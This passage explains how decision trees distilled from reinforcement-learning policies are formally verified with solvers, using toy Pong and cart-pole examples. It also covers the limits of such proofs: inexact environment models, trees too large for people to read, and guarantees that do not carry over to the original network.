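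The tree had 31 nodes, and the solver took less than five seconds. It found a starting state from which the tree loses, even though it had earned a perfect reward in ordinary play. When Bastani and colleagues then made the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

That repair changed the game without changing the policy. An engineer can sometimes do the same, for example by fitting a stronger motor or widening a safety margin. Otherwise, the engineer can let the teacher play from the failing start, add the states it visits to the training data, refit the tree and run the solver again.

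Trees suit this method because the number of regions grows only with the number of leaves. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, far fewer than the combinations of ReLUs that even a small network can require. The solver must still handle many possible sequences of regions over 40 steps, but it can discard most of them early, since a ball at the top of the screen can't be at the bottom one step later.

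### The limits of a proof

A proof about a policy is reliable only if it describes the environment accurately. For the real Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the ball and the opponent move, so they couldn't prove that their tree never loses. Instead, they verified its robustness, which is how far a state can change before the tree's action changes. Robustness helps against small measurement errors, but it doesn't show that the tree chooses good actions.

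For a pole on a cart, the equations are known but not linear. Bastani and colleagues' formula for keeping the pole up uses a linear approximation, which is good only while the pole is nearly upright, and it covers just the first ten steps. They also looked for a region of starting states from which the system settles at its goal, with no limit on the number of steps. This requires an energy-like function that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and always falling as the system moves. They found such a region for their tree, but again by approximating the physics, here with a polynomial of degree 5.

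A tree that a solver can check may be far too large for a person to understand. Reading one of the 1,800-test trees for communicating agents in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* would take five hours at ten seconds per test, and the tree is too long for a reader to remember it all. Its users must therefore trust the solver and whoever chose the properties to check. The proof doesn't cover whether the agents still cooperate when a message is lost, for example, unless someone thought to check that.

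A proof about a student does not automatically apply to its teacher. Suppose a tree provably never loses at toy Pong and agrees with its network in 99.9% of states. The network may still lose by making a single wrong move near the bottom of the screen in one of the remaining 0.1%. The guarantee applies only if the tree replaces the network, or if the two provably act alike in every state that matters.

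A failure found in the tree is easier to apply to the network than a proof about the tree, because an engineer can test it directly. When a solver finds a starting state from which the tree loses, the engineer can run the network from that state. If the network also loses, it has a real fault, even if the tree copies it poorly elsewhere. If the network wins, the tree needs more training at the first state where the two choose different actions.
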